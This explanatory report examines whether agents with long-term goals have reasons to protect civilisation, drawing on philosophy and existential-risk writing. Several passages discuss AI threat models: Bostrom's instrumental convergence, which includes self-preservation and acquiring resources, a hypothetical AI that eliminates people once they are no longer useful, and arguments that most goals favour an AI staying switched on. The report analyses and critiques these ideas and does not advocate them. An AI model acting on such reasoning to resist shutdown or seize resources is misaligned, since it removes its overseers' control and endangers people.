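# How a long time horizon gives an agent reasons to value civilisation's survival

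## What is the argument from a long time horizon to the survival of civilisation?

The argument from a long time horizon is that an agent whose goals reach far into the future has a reason to want civilisation to survive, whatever those goals are, because a collapse would destroy the means of achieving them. The argument belongs to the philosophy of practical reason, which studies what people have reason to do. Writers on humanity's long-term future use it to show that very different people share an interest in preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats on the largest scale. Most moral arguments for preventing such disasters appeal to the good of humanity, but this one is based on what the agent already wants, so it applies even to an agent who does not care about humanity.

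Suppose a rich woman founds a library that she wants to stand and lend books for a thousand years. She builds it in stone, sets up an endowment and writes rules for the trustees who will take over after her death. She also plans for fire, bad investments and lazy trustees, any of which could end the library. A war that killed most people and left the rest farming by hand would end it too, however well it was built, because the roof needs masons, the endowment needs banks and courts, and lending needs people who can read. So she has a reason to care whether civilisation lasts, much as she has a reason to care about the roof. The same goes for a person who cares only about art, because art needs people to make it.

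### The premises

1. The agent has a goal whose achievement lies far in the future.
2. Nobody will achieve that goal unless civilisation survives until then.
3. An agent has a reason to secure whatever its goals depend on.
4. So the agent has a reason to protect civilisation.

The reason in the last line is instrumental, meaning a reason to bring something about because it helps to achieve something else. A chain of such reasons must end in a final value, something the agent values for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) discusses how final value differs from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. The founder might treasure her library for its own sake because her grandfather collected the books, which is a fact about the library's history rather than its internal properties. The argument is of interest for people who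 don't place final value on humanity's survival, since those who do don't need it.

Premise 3 sounds like common sense, and most of the dispute is about its exact form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses a broad notion of a means, which covers causing an end, making up part of it, meeting a precondition for it, and preventing things that might prevent it, as vaccination prevents an illness that could interrupt a school year. Protecting civilisation is a means of the last two kinds, as when keeping the peace prevents a war that would destroy a library.

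Whether the argument applies to an agent "whatever those goals are" depends on which theory of reasons is right. On a desire-based theory, an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy its strongest desires. On a value-based theory, only ends with some independent worth give reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to press it, and a value-based theory presumably does not. The argument therefore applies only to agents whose goals are worth pursuing if a value-based theory is right, but also to people with pointless or nasty goals if a desire-based theory is right, provided that those goals need civilisation.

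Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids taking sides by asking only what agents will do, not what they ought to do. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He wrote mainly about artificial agents, and his first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it survives, so it has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no final value on its own survival. The argument about civilisation has the same form, but concerns the survival of civilisation instead of the agent. The founder will be dead for most of the thousand years and cannot guard the library herself, so she needs the survival of people and institutions able to guard it for her.

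### Three meanings of "time horizon"

Her case also shows that "time horizon" can mean three different lengths of time: how long she will live (perhaps another forty years), how far ahead she can plan in useful detail (perhaps a century), and how far ahead she cares about what happens to the library (a thousand years). This report uses "time horizon" to mean how far ahead an agent cares, and Premise 1 concerns only that.

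People care about what will happen after their deaths, and the best-known argument for this comes from Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He conjectures that few people would be indifferent to this, and that many projects would seem less worth pursuing. His main example is cancer research, which would seem less worthwhile because success may be a long way off and a cure gets its value from helping many people over a long period. Yet researchers cheerfully do this work knowing that most of the benefit will probably come after they die, so everyone else's death would undermine the project in a way that their own does not.

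This is a thought experiment, and Scheffler concedes that people's guesses about how they would react to it are unreliable. He claims to describe only those who share his attitudes. He also thinks that projects of personal comfort and pleasure would suffer least, which leaves room for agents with short horizons. But he argues that to value something is very nearly to want it to last, which would make long horizons common. If he is right, a person can satisfy premise 1 without a thousand-year plan, just by loving a language, a landscape or an institution that could outlive her.

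An agent can have reason to prevent extinction even if it can't predict most of the distant future it cares about. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the limit of useful prediction the "Foresight Horizon" and estimates that reasoning about anything more than a thousand years away is mostly hard, perhaps even over much shorter spans. But it argues that some states of the world, including extinction, are very stable, so an agent can foresee their effects beyond that limit. The founder cannot guess what readers in the year 3000 will want to borrow, but she can be sure that after extinction there will be no readers. The argument is weaker for a collapse that people survive, because they might rebuild, and nobody can say with much confidence how soon.

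### What has to survive

"Civilisation" in premise 2 can mean the human species, organised society, or the capacity to progress. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes several cases in which one of these survives without another. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced technological civilisation never returning, so that the species survives but most of organised society does not. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, which would preserve organised society of a sort but might allow no further progress. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into a new species, or be replaced by one, while everything that people now value about civilisation carried on.

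Different goals depend on different parts of civilisation. A man who wants his family line to continue needs living descendants but could do without cities. The founder needs literacy, law and skilled trades but no new inventions, so an orderly, stagnant society might suit her library well. A person who wants medicine to cure every cancer needs civilisation to continue research as well as survive. Someone who wants mathematics to advance may not need human beings, if humanity's successors are good at it.

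The usual terms for threats to civilisation fit these goals only roughly. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An asteroid large enough to kill everyone poses such a risk, but an ordinary recession does not. Existential safety means that existential risk is low. Greaves points out that extinction is inevitable, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it comes too early.

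The paper *Existential Risks* separates terminal disasters from endurable ones, which may cause great destruction but leave people able to recover or cope. Two centuries of ruin followed by a full recovery would be endurable for humanity but would destroy the founder's library. Permanent stagnation could count as an existential catastrophe even if it left the library untouched. Her instrumental reason to prevent disasters therefore applies to some that are not existential and does not apply to some that are. For an agent whose goal is humanity's long-run development, the disasters that threaten the goal would match the existential ones much more closely.

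### Time, danger and future people

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which later outcomes lose weight in a decision. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a seventh of the same benefit today. One possible source of discounting is pure time preference, which means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reject this as a moral attitude in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that when something happens does not affect how much it matters. The founder could agree with them and still give less weight to the library's tenth century, because the library may not last that long.

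That second source of discounting depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a person dies, or that civilisation ends, given survival so far. If civilisation faced a constant hazard of one in a thousand each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting the thousand years the founder has in mind.

The last idea concerns whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, possible future people count as well, including those whose existence depends on present choices. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived out a healthy life, the grief and lonely old age of the last generation would matter on either view. On an impersonal view, the good lives that nobody would go on to live could matter too. Greaves notes that if the value of an outcome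 is the sum of everyone's welfare, it follows quite naturally that early extinction would be enormously bad, but that the implications of a person-affecting view are less clear.

The founder can ignore this debate, because she needs future people as readers and trustees whether or not their welfare matters to her. But if an agent's goal is human welfare, the choice between the two views helps determine whether the distant future contains anything for it to care about.

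### How strong a reason

The three premises, as they stand, support the conclusion that the agent has some reason to protect civilisation, provided that it can do something that makes a difference. This is a weaker claim than that the agent has a strong reason, or a reason that outweighs its others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a normative reason favours an action, but a single such reason need not settle what a person ought to do all things considered.

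The library cannot exist without civilisation, but the founder may still have less reason to protect civilisation than to preserve the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosophers Jackson and Pargetter that supports this. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and he cannot review it without first accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he would write it. Procrastinate seems to have less reason than Dispatch to accept, even though accepting is equally necessary for both. Some philosophers reply that Procrastinate ought to accept and to write the review. Civilisation's survival is like the commission, because the library depends on it but may burn down even if civilisation survives.

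There is also a gap between civilisation's survival, which her goal requires, and any particular thing that she could do about it. No gift of hers is necessary for survival and none would guarantee it. What a gift can do is change the odds, and the effect on her goal is then

gain in the chance of the goal = *d* × (*p* − *q*),

where *d* is the rise in the chance that civilisation survives, *p* is the chance of reaching the goal if it survives, and *q* is the chance if it does not. Some invented figures give a sense of scale. Let the library have a 10 per cent chance of lasting if civilisation does, and none otherwise. A gift to an asteroid survey that raises the chance of survival by one in a million then raises the library's chance by one in ten million. Suppose that the same money spent on sprinklers would lift the 10 per cent to 12. With the 37 per cent chance of survival from above,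 that is worth about 0.7 of a percentage point, some 70,000 times as much as the gift. The library depends entirely on civilisation, and the founder should still buy the sprinklers.

The comparison gives a different result for an agent whose goal grows with civilisation. Sprinklers protect one building, whereas all the art that anyone will ever make depends on civilisation's survival. For a person who cares about all that art, even a tiny change in the odds of survival might be worth more than anything she could do for a single gallery. Either agent's reason to give could also disappear. If governments would find and deflect every dangerous asteroid without the gift, the gift would be superfluous, and on the view presented as most plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason at all to take a superfluous means.

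It is even harder to establish a reason that outweighs the agent's others, because that depends on what those other reasons are and on what protecting civilisation would require the agent to do or give up. Some means are too wicked to consider. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, the only way to improve a college's policy is to kill the old don who blocks every change, and some philosophers deny that this gives anyone even a weak reason to kill him. A means can also defeat the goal it is meant to serve. If the founder gave her entire fortune to pandemic defence, she would improve the odds that there will be readers in a thousand years, but there would be no library for them to use.

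## Does nearly every long-term goal depend on civilisation surviving?

The founder needs civilisation because a library needs readers, and a different goal might need nothing of the kind. But an old argument among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, extends her reason to almost anything that a person could value. It begins with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She could spend her days in galleries, go into finance and give her earnings to artists, or campaign for public arts funding. She should also pay attention to the ways in which the world might end, for the same reason as the founder. The argument then puts a blank in place of art:

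1. [Blank] is good in itself.
2. If all life died out, that would destroy [blank] and prevent any more of it.
3. So it is good to reduce existential risk, even if only for the sake of [blank].

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has listed about 150 values, from abundance, achievement and adventure to wealth, welfare and wisdom. Some of them conflict, like communism and property, and others are nasty, like envy and racism. A miser who wants wealth and a monk who wants to renounce it have opposite goals, but nobody could pursue either goal if everyone died.

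Step 2 is easy to accept partly because it concerns the death of all life. Nature is on the list, and forests would outlast most of the disasters that could end civilisation. Peace, also on the list, requires people if it means neighbours living in harmony, but not if it only means the absence of war.

A person who cannot decide which of these values is right may have a stronger reason to protect civilisation than someone who has decided. Someone torn between art and friendship will have wasted her gifts to galleries if friendship turns out to be what matters, whereas civilisation's survival keeps both possible.

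### From good to most important

Almost everyone already agrees that the end of the world would be bad. The argument becomes interesting if it shows that reducing the risk is the most important thing the art lover could do, even compared with promoting art directly. Its supporters doubt that one lifetime of promoting art would outweigh all the art that future people could make. Whether they are right depends on how likely a catastrophe is in the near future, how much anyone can do about it, and how much weight the art lover gives to distant centuries.

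Let *r* be the chance that a catastrophe ends civilisation this century, *s* the share of that risk that her gift would remove, and *T* the number of further years for which people would otherwise go on making art. If every year's art counts equally, the gift is worth about

*r* × *s* × *T*

years of the world's art. Suppose that *r* is 1 per cent, *s* is one in a million and *T* is ten thousand years. The gift is then worth one ten-thousandth of a year's art. If the same money would pay artists to produce one hundred-thousandth of a year's art, protecting civilisation is ten times better. But if any one of the three numbers were a hundred times smaller, paying the artists would be ten times better. (Discounting the future has much the same effect as a smaller *T*.)

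These figures are invented, and real estimates of *r* and *s* could easily be wrong by more than a factor of a hundred. Supporters of the argument correctly reply that being very uncertain about a risk is different from thinking it small, but this does not show that the risk is large or that a gift would reduce it.

The comparison also assumes that a gift to artists has only a one-time effect. But a music school might train composers for centuries, and a good way of teaching the violin could last as long as people play it. If a gift permanently raised the world's output of art by a fraction *b*, it would be worth about *b* × *T* years of art, and *T* would cancel out of the comparison. In the example, *r* × *s* is one in a hundred million, so the art lover should prefer any project that would permanently raise the output of art by a larger fraction. Few projects have effects that last ten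 thousand years, but a long future increases the value of those that do, just as it increases the value of survival.

An argument that the art lover, the miser and the monk should all support the same cause is also a little suspicious, particularly if the person making it already worked for that cause.

### Is survival on Bostrom's list?

The argument with the blank has the same form as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He names five means that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

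The survival of civilisation is not on Bostrom's list. His most extreme case is a superintelligent agent that has no rivals and is far better than any human at reasoning about means and ends. It could build its own factories and spacecraft and might have no use for anyone else's, whereas people rely on what others build. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent goal for people in present-day societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their final goals. Filing would be no use to a hermit on an uninhabited island, but it is still useful to the millions of people who have to do it. Civilisation's survival could be convergent in the same limited way, for agents who depend on other people.

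Older arguments about convergent reasons also concern agents of this kind. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin cites Kant, who on a common reading argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have a reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help each other. He also cites John Rawls, who based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which a reasonable person would want whatever else she wanted. The argument about civilisation extends Kant's reasoning past the agent's death, after which only other people can advance her goals.

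### A test of dependence

A goal depends on civilisation if its chance of success is higher when civilisation survives (*p*) than when it does not (*q*). In the formula for the gain in a goal's chances, *d* × (*p* − *q*), the difference *p* − *q* measures how much the goal depends on civilisation. The value of *q* may vary with how civilisation ends, so the table below separates a collapse that leaves a few people farming by hand, who never rebuild, from one that leaves nobody. The percentages are guesses about the world five hundred years from now, and only the large differences between them matter.

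| Goal | Civilisation survives | A few farmers survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man has living descendants | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Some children grow up speaking Welsh | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| A scholarship has paid out every year | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors can cure every cancer | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| An oil painting is in good condition | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| A steel plaque on the Moon is legible | 95 | 98 | 98 |

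The goals that need only living people fail completely if nobody survives, but they have some chance after a collapse that leaves survivors. Welsh might even do better in a valley cut off from English-language television, if enough speakers survived. The scholarship also needs banks, courts and a university, and the cancer cure needs laboratories and the industries that supply them, so for these goals a collapse with survivors is as bad as extinction.

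Physical objects differ greatly in how much their survival depends on civilisation. An oil painting needs people to maintain the building that keeps it dry. The plaque on the Moon doesn't, because the Moon has no rain, and it is slightly more likely to survive if nobody is left who could remove it.

A goal that someone can finish depends on civilisation only until it is finished. If a mathematician wants a certain theorem proved, and someone proves it in 2060, a collapse in 2100 comes too late to prevent that. If she also wants later generations to understand the proof, she needs civilisation to last for as long as she wants them to understand it.

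Like the founder's library, the scholarship cannot outlast civilisation, but it will probably fail anyway, so extinction would reduce its chance of lasting by only 5 percentage points. Extinction would reduce the painting's chance by 49 points, even though the painting has a slim chance of lasting with no one to look after it. A given improvement in civilisation's odds of survival therefore raises the painting's chance of lasting by almost ten times as much as the scholarship's.

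### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Several philosophers have criticised Bostrom's inference that agents will probably pursue what would be useful to them, mostly in response to the fear that advanced AI systems would seek power and use it against people. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

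Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes claims that he thinks people confuse. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a still stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

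The claim that long-term goals depend on civilisation is a case of Goal Realization, so Thorstad's objection does not refute it. The objection does count against the prediction that people with long-term goals will therefore work to protect civilisation. Scruples like those that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank are less of an obstacle here, since donating to an asteroid survey harms nobody. But a donor could spend the money on her other goals instead, and she may trust other people to deal with asteroids.

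Sharadin's objection begins with what it means for an act to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the act makes success more likely, but it is hard to say more likely than what. Suppose Artie wants a job. He will get it if he emails the head of department or the dean, and lose it if he emails the president of the college. If he doesn't email the head of department, he will email the dean. Emailing the head of department therefore makes him no more likely to get the job than he would otherwise have been. Yet it seems absurd to conclude that the email doesn't promote his goal, since it guarantees him the job.

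Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* if

pr(*G* | *A*) > pr(*G* | *B*),

which means that *G* is more likely given *A* than given *B*. Emailing the head of department rather than the president promotes Artie's goal, and emailing the head of department rather than the dean does not.

Many goals give an agent no reason to acquire vast resources rather than moderate ones, which weakens Bostrom's claim that almost any agent would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources. For nearly any goal, acquiring vast resources is better than acquiring none, but that is worrying only if an agent has to choose between those two. A man who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop needs a dollar, and a million dollars would not improve his chances. Even for an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, Sharadin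 argues that trying to get vast resources may be a worse choice than trying to get moderate ones, because the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways.

The claim about civilisation holds up better because the dependence test already names its alternatives. Survival rather than extinction promotes five of the six goals in the table. Sharadin's point about gum applies to some of them when the alternative is a few surviving farmers, since someone who cares only about the Welsh language may need little more than villages full of children. His account is a stronger objection to the step from good to most important. Giving to the asteroid survey promotes the founder's goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with buying sprinklers. Her library's dependence on civilisation does not determine which comparison she faces.

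Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, whatever the probabilities. If the match is judged over the world's whole history, the founder would still promote her goal by stopping a war that would have burned the library. A gift that only made war less likely would not promote her goal if no war would have come anyway. But Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually add that raising the probability of success also promotes a goal, in which case the gift would count.

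### Possible goals and actual goals

"Nearly every long-term goal" could mean nearly every goal people have, or nearly every goal any agent could have. Gallow's main result counts against the claim about possible goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He models her desires as a score for each possible world, which is higher the better that world satisfies them. He then assumes that her desires are picked at random in such a way that every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and learning one world's score reveals nothing about the others. Gallow proves that, under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer one of any two acts as the other. So if one act would save civilisation and the other would let it end, she is as likely to prefer the second as the first.

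This result makes sense because every set of desires has an opposite that ranks all outcomes in reverse. The opposite of wanting a scholarship to pay out every year is wanting it never to pay out, and an empty planet satisfies that desire. The result still holds if scores are not independent, as long as each set of desires is as likely as its opposite. For example, anyone who wants the library to stand in 2500 might also want it to stand in 2501.

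Gallow finds that Sia, an agent with random desires, is more likely to choose some kinds of act than others, including acts that leave her more choices later. In one of his examples, she can take today's prize and end the game or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and the choice repeats for many days. She will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be better than all the others. The same effect could favour saving civilisation. If a surviving civilisation could develop in nine ways and Sia could choose among them, an empty planet would be her favourite of the ten outcomes only one time in ten.

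The founder cannot choose this way, because she will be dead. If later generations steer civilisation by their own goals, she has to compare a lottery over nine outcomes with the certainty of an empty planet, and random desires would again favour each equally often. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that a choice is more likely than it would be if every option had an equal chance, so a bias of this kind does not support a confident prediction about what Sia will do.

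If "every goal" means every possible goal, Gallow's theorem therefore weakens the claim about civilisation as much as it weakens claims about power-seeking. Gallow also proves that infinitely many sets of desires favour survival and infinitely many don't, so the share that favours it is defined only once someone chooses how to weight them. The share is half under his weighting, but nearly all if we count the words on Oesterheld's list.

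Thorstad criticises another way of counting, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues devised. They take the scores an agent gives to outcomes, shuffle them among those outcomes, and count how many shuffles favour each act. An act that can lead to many outcomes usually wins, because the highest score is more likely to land on one of them. Since being switched off is a single outcome, most shuffles favour staying switched on.

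Thorstad then imagines replacing that single outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles favour going there, though a sensible agent might see little difference between counting sheep for ever and being switched off. How outcomes are counted also matters for an empty planet. It will rarely get the highest score as a single outcome, but if every arrangement of its sand dunes is a separate outcome, one of those arrangements usually will.

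This problem doesn't arise for goals that people actually hold, because the natural way to count those is by how many people hold them. Bostrom remarks that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. The claim that nearly every long-term goal depends on civilisation surviving has to be true only within that cluster.

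There is also a good explanation of why it would be true there. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he denies that this is luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He learned his values, as everyone does. People learn much of this from parents, friends and teachers, so it is unsurprising that so many of their values involve other people. Friendship, justice, honesty and most of the other items on Oesterheld's list cannot exist without somebody to practise them.

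The list is still weak evidence about what people want for the distant future. A woman who values friendship may only want to keep her own friends, which is not a long-term goal. The claim is about people who want friendship, art or justice to exist long after they die. Nearly all of them would be less likely to get what they want if nobody survived. A smaller majority would be less likely to get it if only a few farmers survived, and the size of that majority could be measured by a survey asking people what they hope for in five hundred years' time.

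The exceptions may also be rarer than they look. A plaque on the Moon would be just as legible without civilisation. But if the man who pays to put it there wants it to last because he hopes people will read it, he needs readers as much as the founder does.

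## Which agents with long-term goals have no such reason, or the opposite one?

The man who wants his plaque on the Moon to stay legible has a goal that reaches far into the future and no reason to protect civilisation. Several other kinds of agent are in the same position, and a few have a reason to want civilisation to end. Most of them deny one of the argument's three premises: that the goal's achievement lies far in the future, that nobody will achieve it unless civilisation survives, and that an agent has a reason to secure whatever its goals depend on. (Egoists and people who care only about the next few decades have no long-term goals in the first place.)

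### Goals that someone can finish, and goals that need nobody

A novelist who wants nobody ever to read his letters has a goal that covers the whole future, but he can achieve it now by burning them, so Premise 1 is false of him. If he locked them in a vault instead, civilisation's survival would threaten his goal, because later generations might have better tools for opening it.

A goal can also be finished if it has a limit. Someone might think it vital that the world has produced some great music, but that any further music has no moral significance. If Bach wrote enough, her goal gives her no reason to protect civilisation. But if she wants some new music in every century, she needs civilisation to survive, because Bach's work counts only towards his own century.

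A footnote of Bostrom's suggests a reply to this exception. He imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no better use for the resources. The novelist may likewise wonder whether his publisher kept copies. So an agent whose goal looks finished can still have some reason to keep its means, though usually a weak one.

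Premise 2 is false for the man with the plaque, and perhaps for a conservationist who wants wolves to roam the Carpathians in a thousand years. Wolves might do better without people, but a disaster that killed everyone would help her only if it spared the wolves and the deer they eat. She still has a reason to help prevent any disaster that would kill them too. Over a long enough time, she may also need people to deflect an asteroid.

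### Agents who need a different civilisation, or none at all

The person who wants mathematics to advance might not even need humanity's successors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that if humanity died out, another species might evolve and build a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left, or extraterrestrials might settle this part of the universe. If she puts the chance of more mathematics after our extinction at one in five, *q* is 20 per cent instead of zero, and her reason to protect our civilisation is weaker. It disappears only if she thinks the others would do just as well. If she also wants people to read her proofs, another species is unlikely to help with that.

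No human could do civilisation's work alone, but a powerful enough agent might, or might force others to do it. A long horizon can then give the agent a reason to compete with civilisation for resources. Suppose seizing a mine uses up 50 units of whatever the agent wants, and the mine yields one unit a year. An agent with a thirty-year horizon leaves the mine to its owners, but one with a thousand-year horizon gains 950 units by taking it. A king who wants his dynasty to rule for a thousand years may have this kind of reason to conquer his neighbours.

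The best reply is that agents usually lose less by bargaining than by going to war. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that even two agents who care nothing for each other may cooperate to avoid the heavy losses of fighting over resources. This argument holds only if the stronger side would also lose heavily by fighting.

Bostrom imagines an artificial agent with technology advanced enough to turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted. It could acquire more of both across the universe by launching one spacecraft able to copy itself. Even an agent that cared only about one small region could use resources from elsewhere to build defences around it. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would often have a reason to keep acquiring resources and to eliminate threats, and adds that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. An agent that wanted only to calculate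 the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this produced more digits, and destroy them once it did not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI that wants digits of pi, one that wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one that wants its reward button to stay pushed. All three could use factories, which can make computers, diamonds, or weapons to guard the button. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a superintelligence would probably be very dangerous to people, whatever its exact goal. Such an AI would have a reason to keep some of civilisation's infrastructure but none to keep its people.

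How far this exception extends depends on the agent's power. Bostrom says that agents that can't easily acquire resources, or that have competitors as strong as themselves, may not find expansion worthwhile. An AI that needs people to run its power stations and make its chips is in much the same position as the library's founder. The earlier objections to predicting agents' behaviour from what would be useful to them also apply here.

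### Honouring a value without promoting it

Premise 3 fails for someone who values a thing but sees no need to bring about more of it. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which means increasing it in the world, from honouring it, which means respecting it in one's own conduct. A pacifist who honours peace will not fight, even in a war that would prevent a bigger one, although promoting peace might require her to enlist.

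Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that best promotes the good, and Pettit notes in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* that they may count things other than happiness as good. The founder reasons this way about her library. Many followers of Kant and Aristotle, and many religious people, give more weight to honouring values than to promoting them. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, the pacifist would have honoured peace to the end of her life, and her commitment to it would not have required her to pay for an asteroid survey.

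The usual reply is that hardly anyone only honours values and never promotes them. Most moral codes that forbid killing and lying also require people to help each other, and helping means trying to bring about a result. A pacifist who would pull a drowning child out of a pond has some reason to prevent a flood that would drown a million people. But this reason comes from the people in danger, so it does not grow with the number of peaceful centuries that might follow.

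She might also owe something to the dead. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) considers an argument from the philosopher Annette Baier. Earlier generations worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would continue, so by accepting what they left us we take on an obligation not to end it. Somebody who only honours values could accept this, because the obligation concerns her own conduct towards earlier generations. It forbids her to wreck civilisation more clearly than it requires her to protect it. Pettigrew thinks it doesn't forbid wrecking civilisation in every case, because earlier generations wanted humanity to continue in a good condition.

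People who put family and neighbours before distant strangers may still have reason to protect a civilisation that consists mostly of strangers. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to reverse eventually and favour hastening the end.

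### Agents who expect the future to be bad

Some agents have impartial reasons to favour civilisation's end. Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters, and antinatalists hold that it is generally bad to bring anyone into existence. Others value happiness too, but give priority to preventing suffering on a vast scale, which might follow if civilisation spread to other planets. All of them can have long horizons. In the formula *d* × (*p* − *q*), the chance that their goal succeeds if nobody survives (*q*) is higher than the chance if civilisation survives (*p*), so anything that protects civilisation makes their goal less likely to succeed.

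An antinatalist has reason to want civilisation to end only if nobody survives. A collapse that left a few farmers alive would be close to the worst result for an antinatalist, because people would go on having children, and those children would grow up without anaesthetics. Even human extinction would not end the suffering of animals.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that, on most consequentialist views, work to reduce extinction risk has positive expected value, meaning its possible results are good on average when weighted by probability. For most of the argument they add up the welfare of all sentient beings, however far in the future. They assume that nearly all the value or disvalue lies in futures where people or their successors settle other planets, because those futures contain the most beings.

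They begin by assuming that life on other planets would resemble life on Earth. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and wild animals may too. There are between a hundred million and ten billion times as many insects and spiders as people, so the result depends heavily on how much each one counts. In their model, the future is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, so this part of the argument is inconclusive.

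Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future agents will want. Powerful technology would let these agents shape the world to suit themselves. They might share the values we would hold after long reflection, care about things we are indifferent to, or want exactly what we would most want to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is very unlikely, because there are so many possible values that few will be exact opposites of ours. But the same reasoning makes an exact match just as unlikely, so they also need a reason to expect agreement. They suggest that future agents will have more time and knowledge to reflect, and that most people today would already rather see others happy than suffering.

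This argument's weak point is that enormous suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. People built factory farms to produce cheap meat, and most of them had no wish to hurt chickens. Future agents might create huge numbers of conscious digital minds to do their work and care just as little about their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, but reply that even a little concern for such minds could greatly reduce their suffering. They also expect future agents to create far more minds designed for happiness than for misery. That would do little to reassure someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

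Keeping humanity going would let wiser descendants decide whether to settle other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that this option adds little value, because descendants wise enough to hold back would probably have settled space humanely anyway, while cruel or indifferent ones would not hold back. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

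A pessimist should also consider what would happen without us. If extraterrestrials or the descendants of some other animal would settle space instead, and would care even less than humans about suffering, then human extinction would make things worse. The universe might also already contain suffering that only an advanced civilisation could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20 per cent chance that the universe contains beings or things we would care about if we knew more, and that altruistic future agents would then use a quarter of their resources to relieve what is bad there. They also guess that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to kind ends as to cruel ones. On these figures, someone who counts only suffering should expect future agents to relieve about twice as much of it as they deliberately create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the figures wild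 guesses and the result an upper bound. If the chance were 10 per cent, the two amounts would be about equal.

Their most persuasive point holds even if the future won't be good. Nuclear war and pandemics are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values or in the middle of an arms race. Work to prevent such disasters also tends to make the world more peaceful and cooperative. Even someone who would not mind a painless extinction would welcome these effects. But they are a reason to prevent collapses and wars, and a pessimist might find a way to do that more directly.

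Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that targeted work to reduce extinction risk may look "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to an agent who cares mostly about suffering, has unusual values and is sure of them. They quote three writers sympathetic to such views. Lukas Gloor finds most of this work unpromising and possibly harmful by the standards of those who put suffering first. Brian Tomasik does not support it, except where it concerns advanced AI, and recommends projects that more clearly reduce suffering. David Pearce argues that only people or their successors could ever end the cruelties of nature, and sees no benefit in contemplating the destruction of civilisation.

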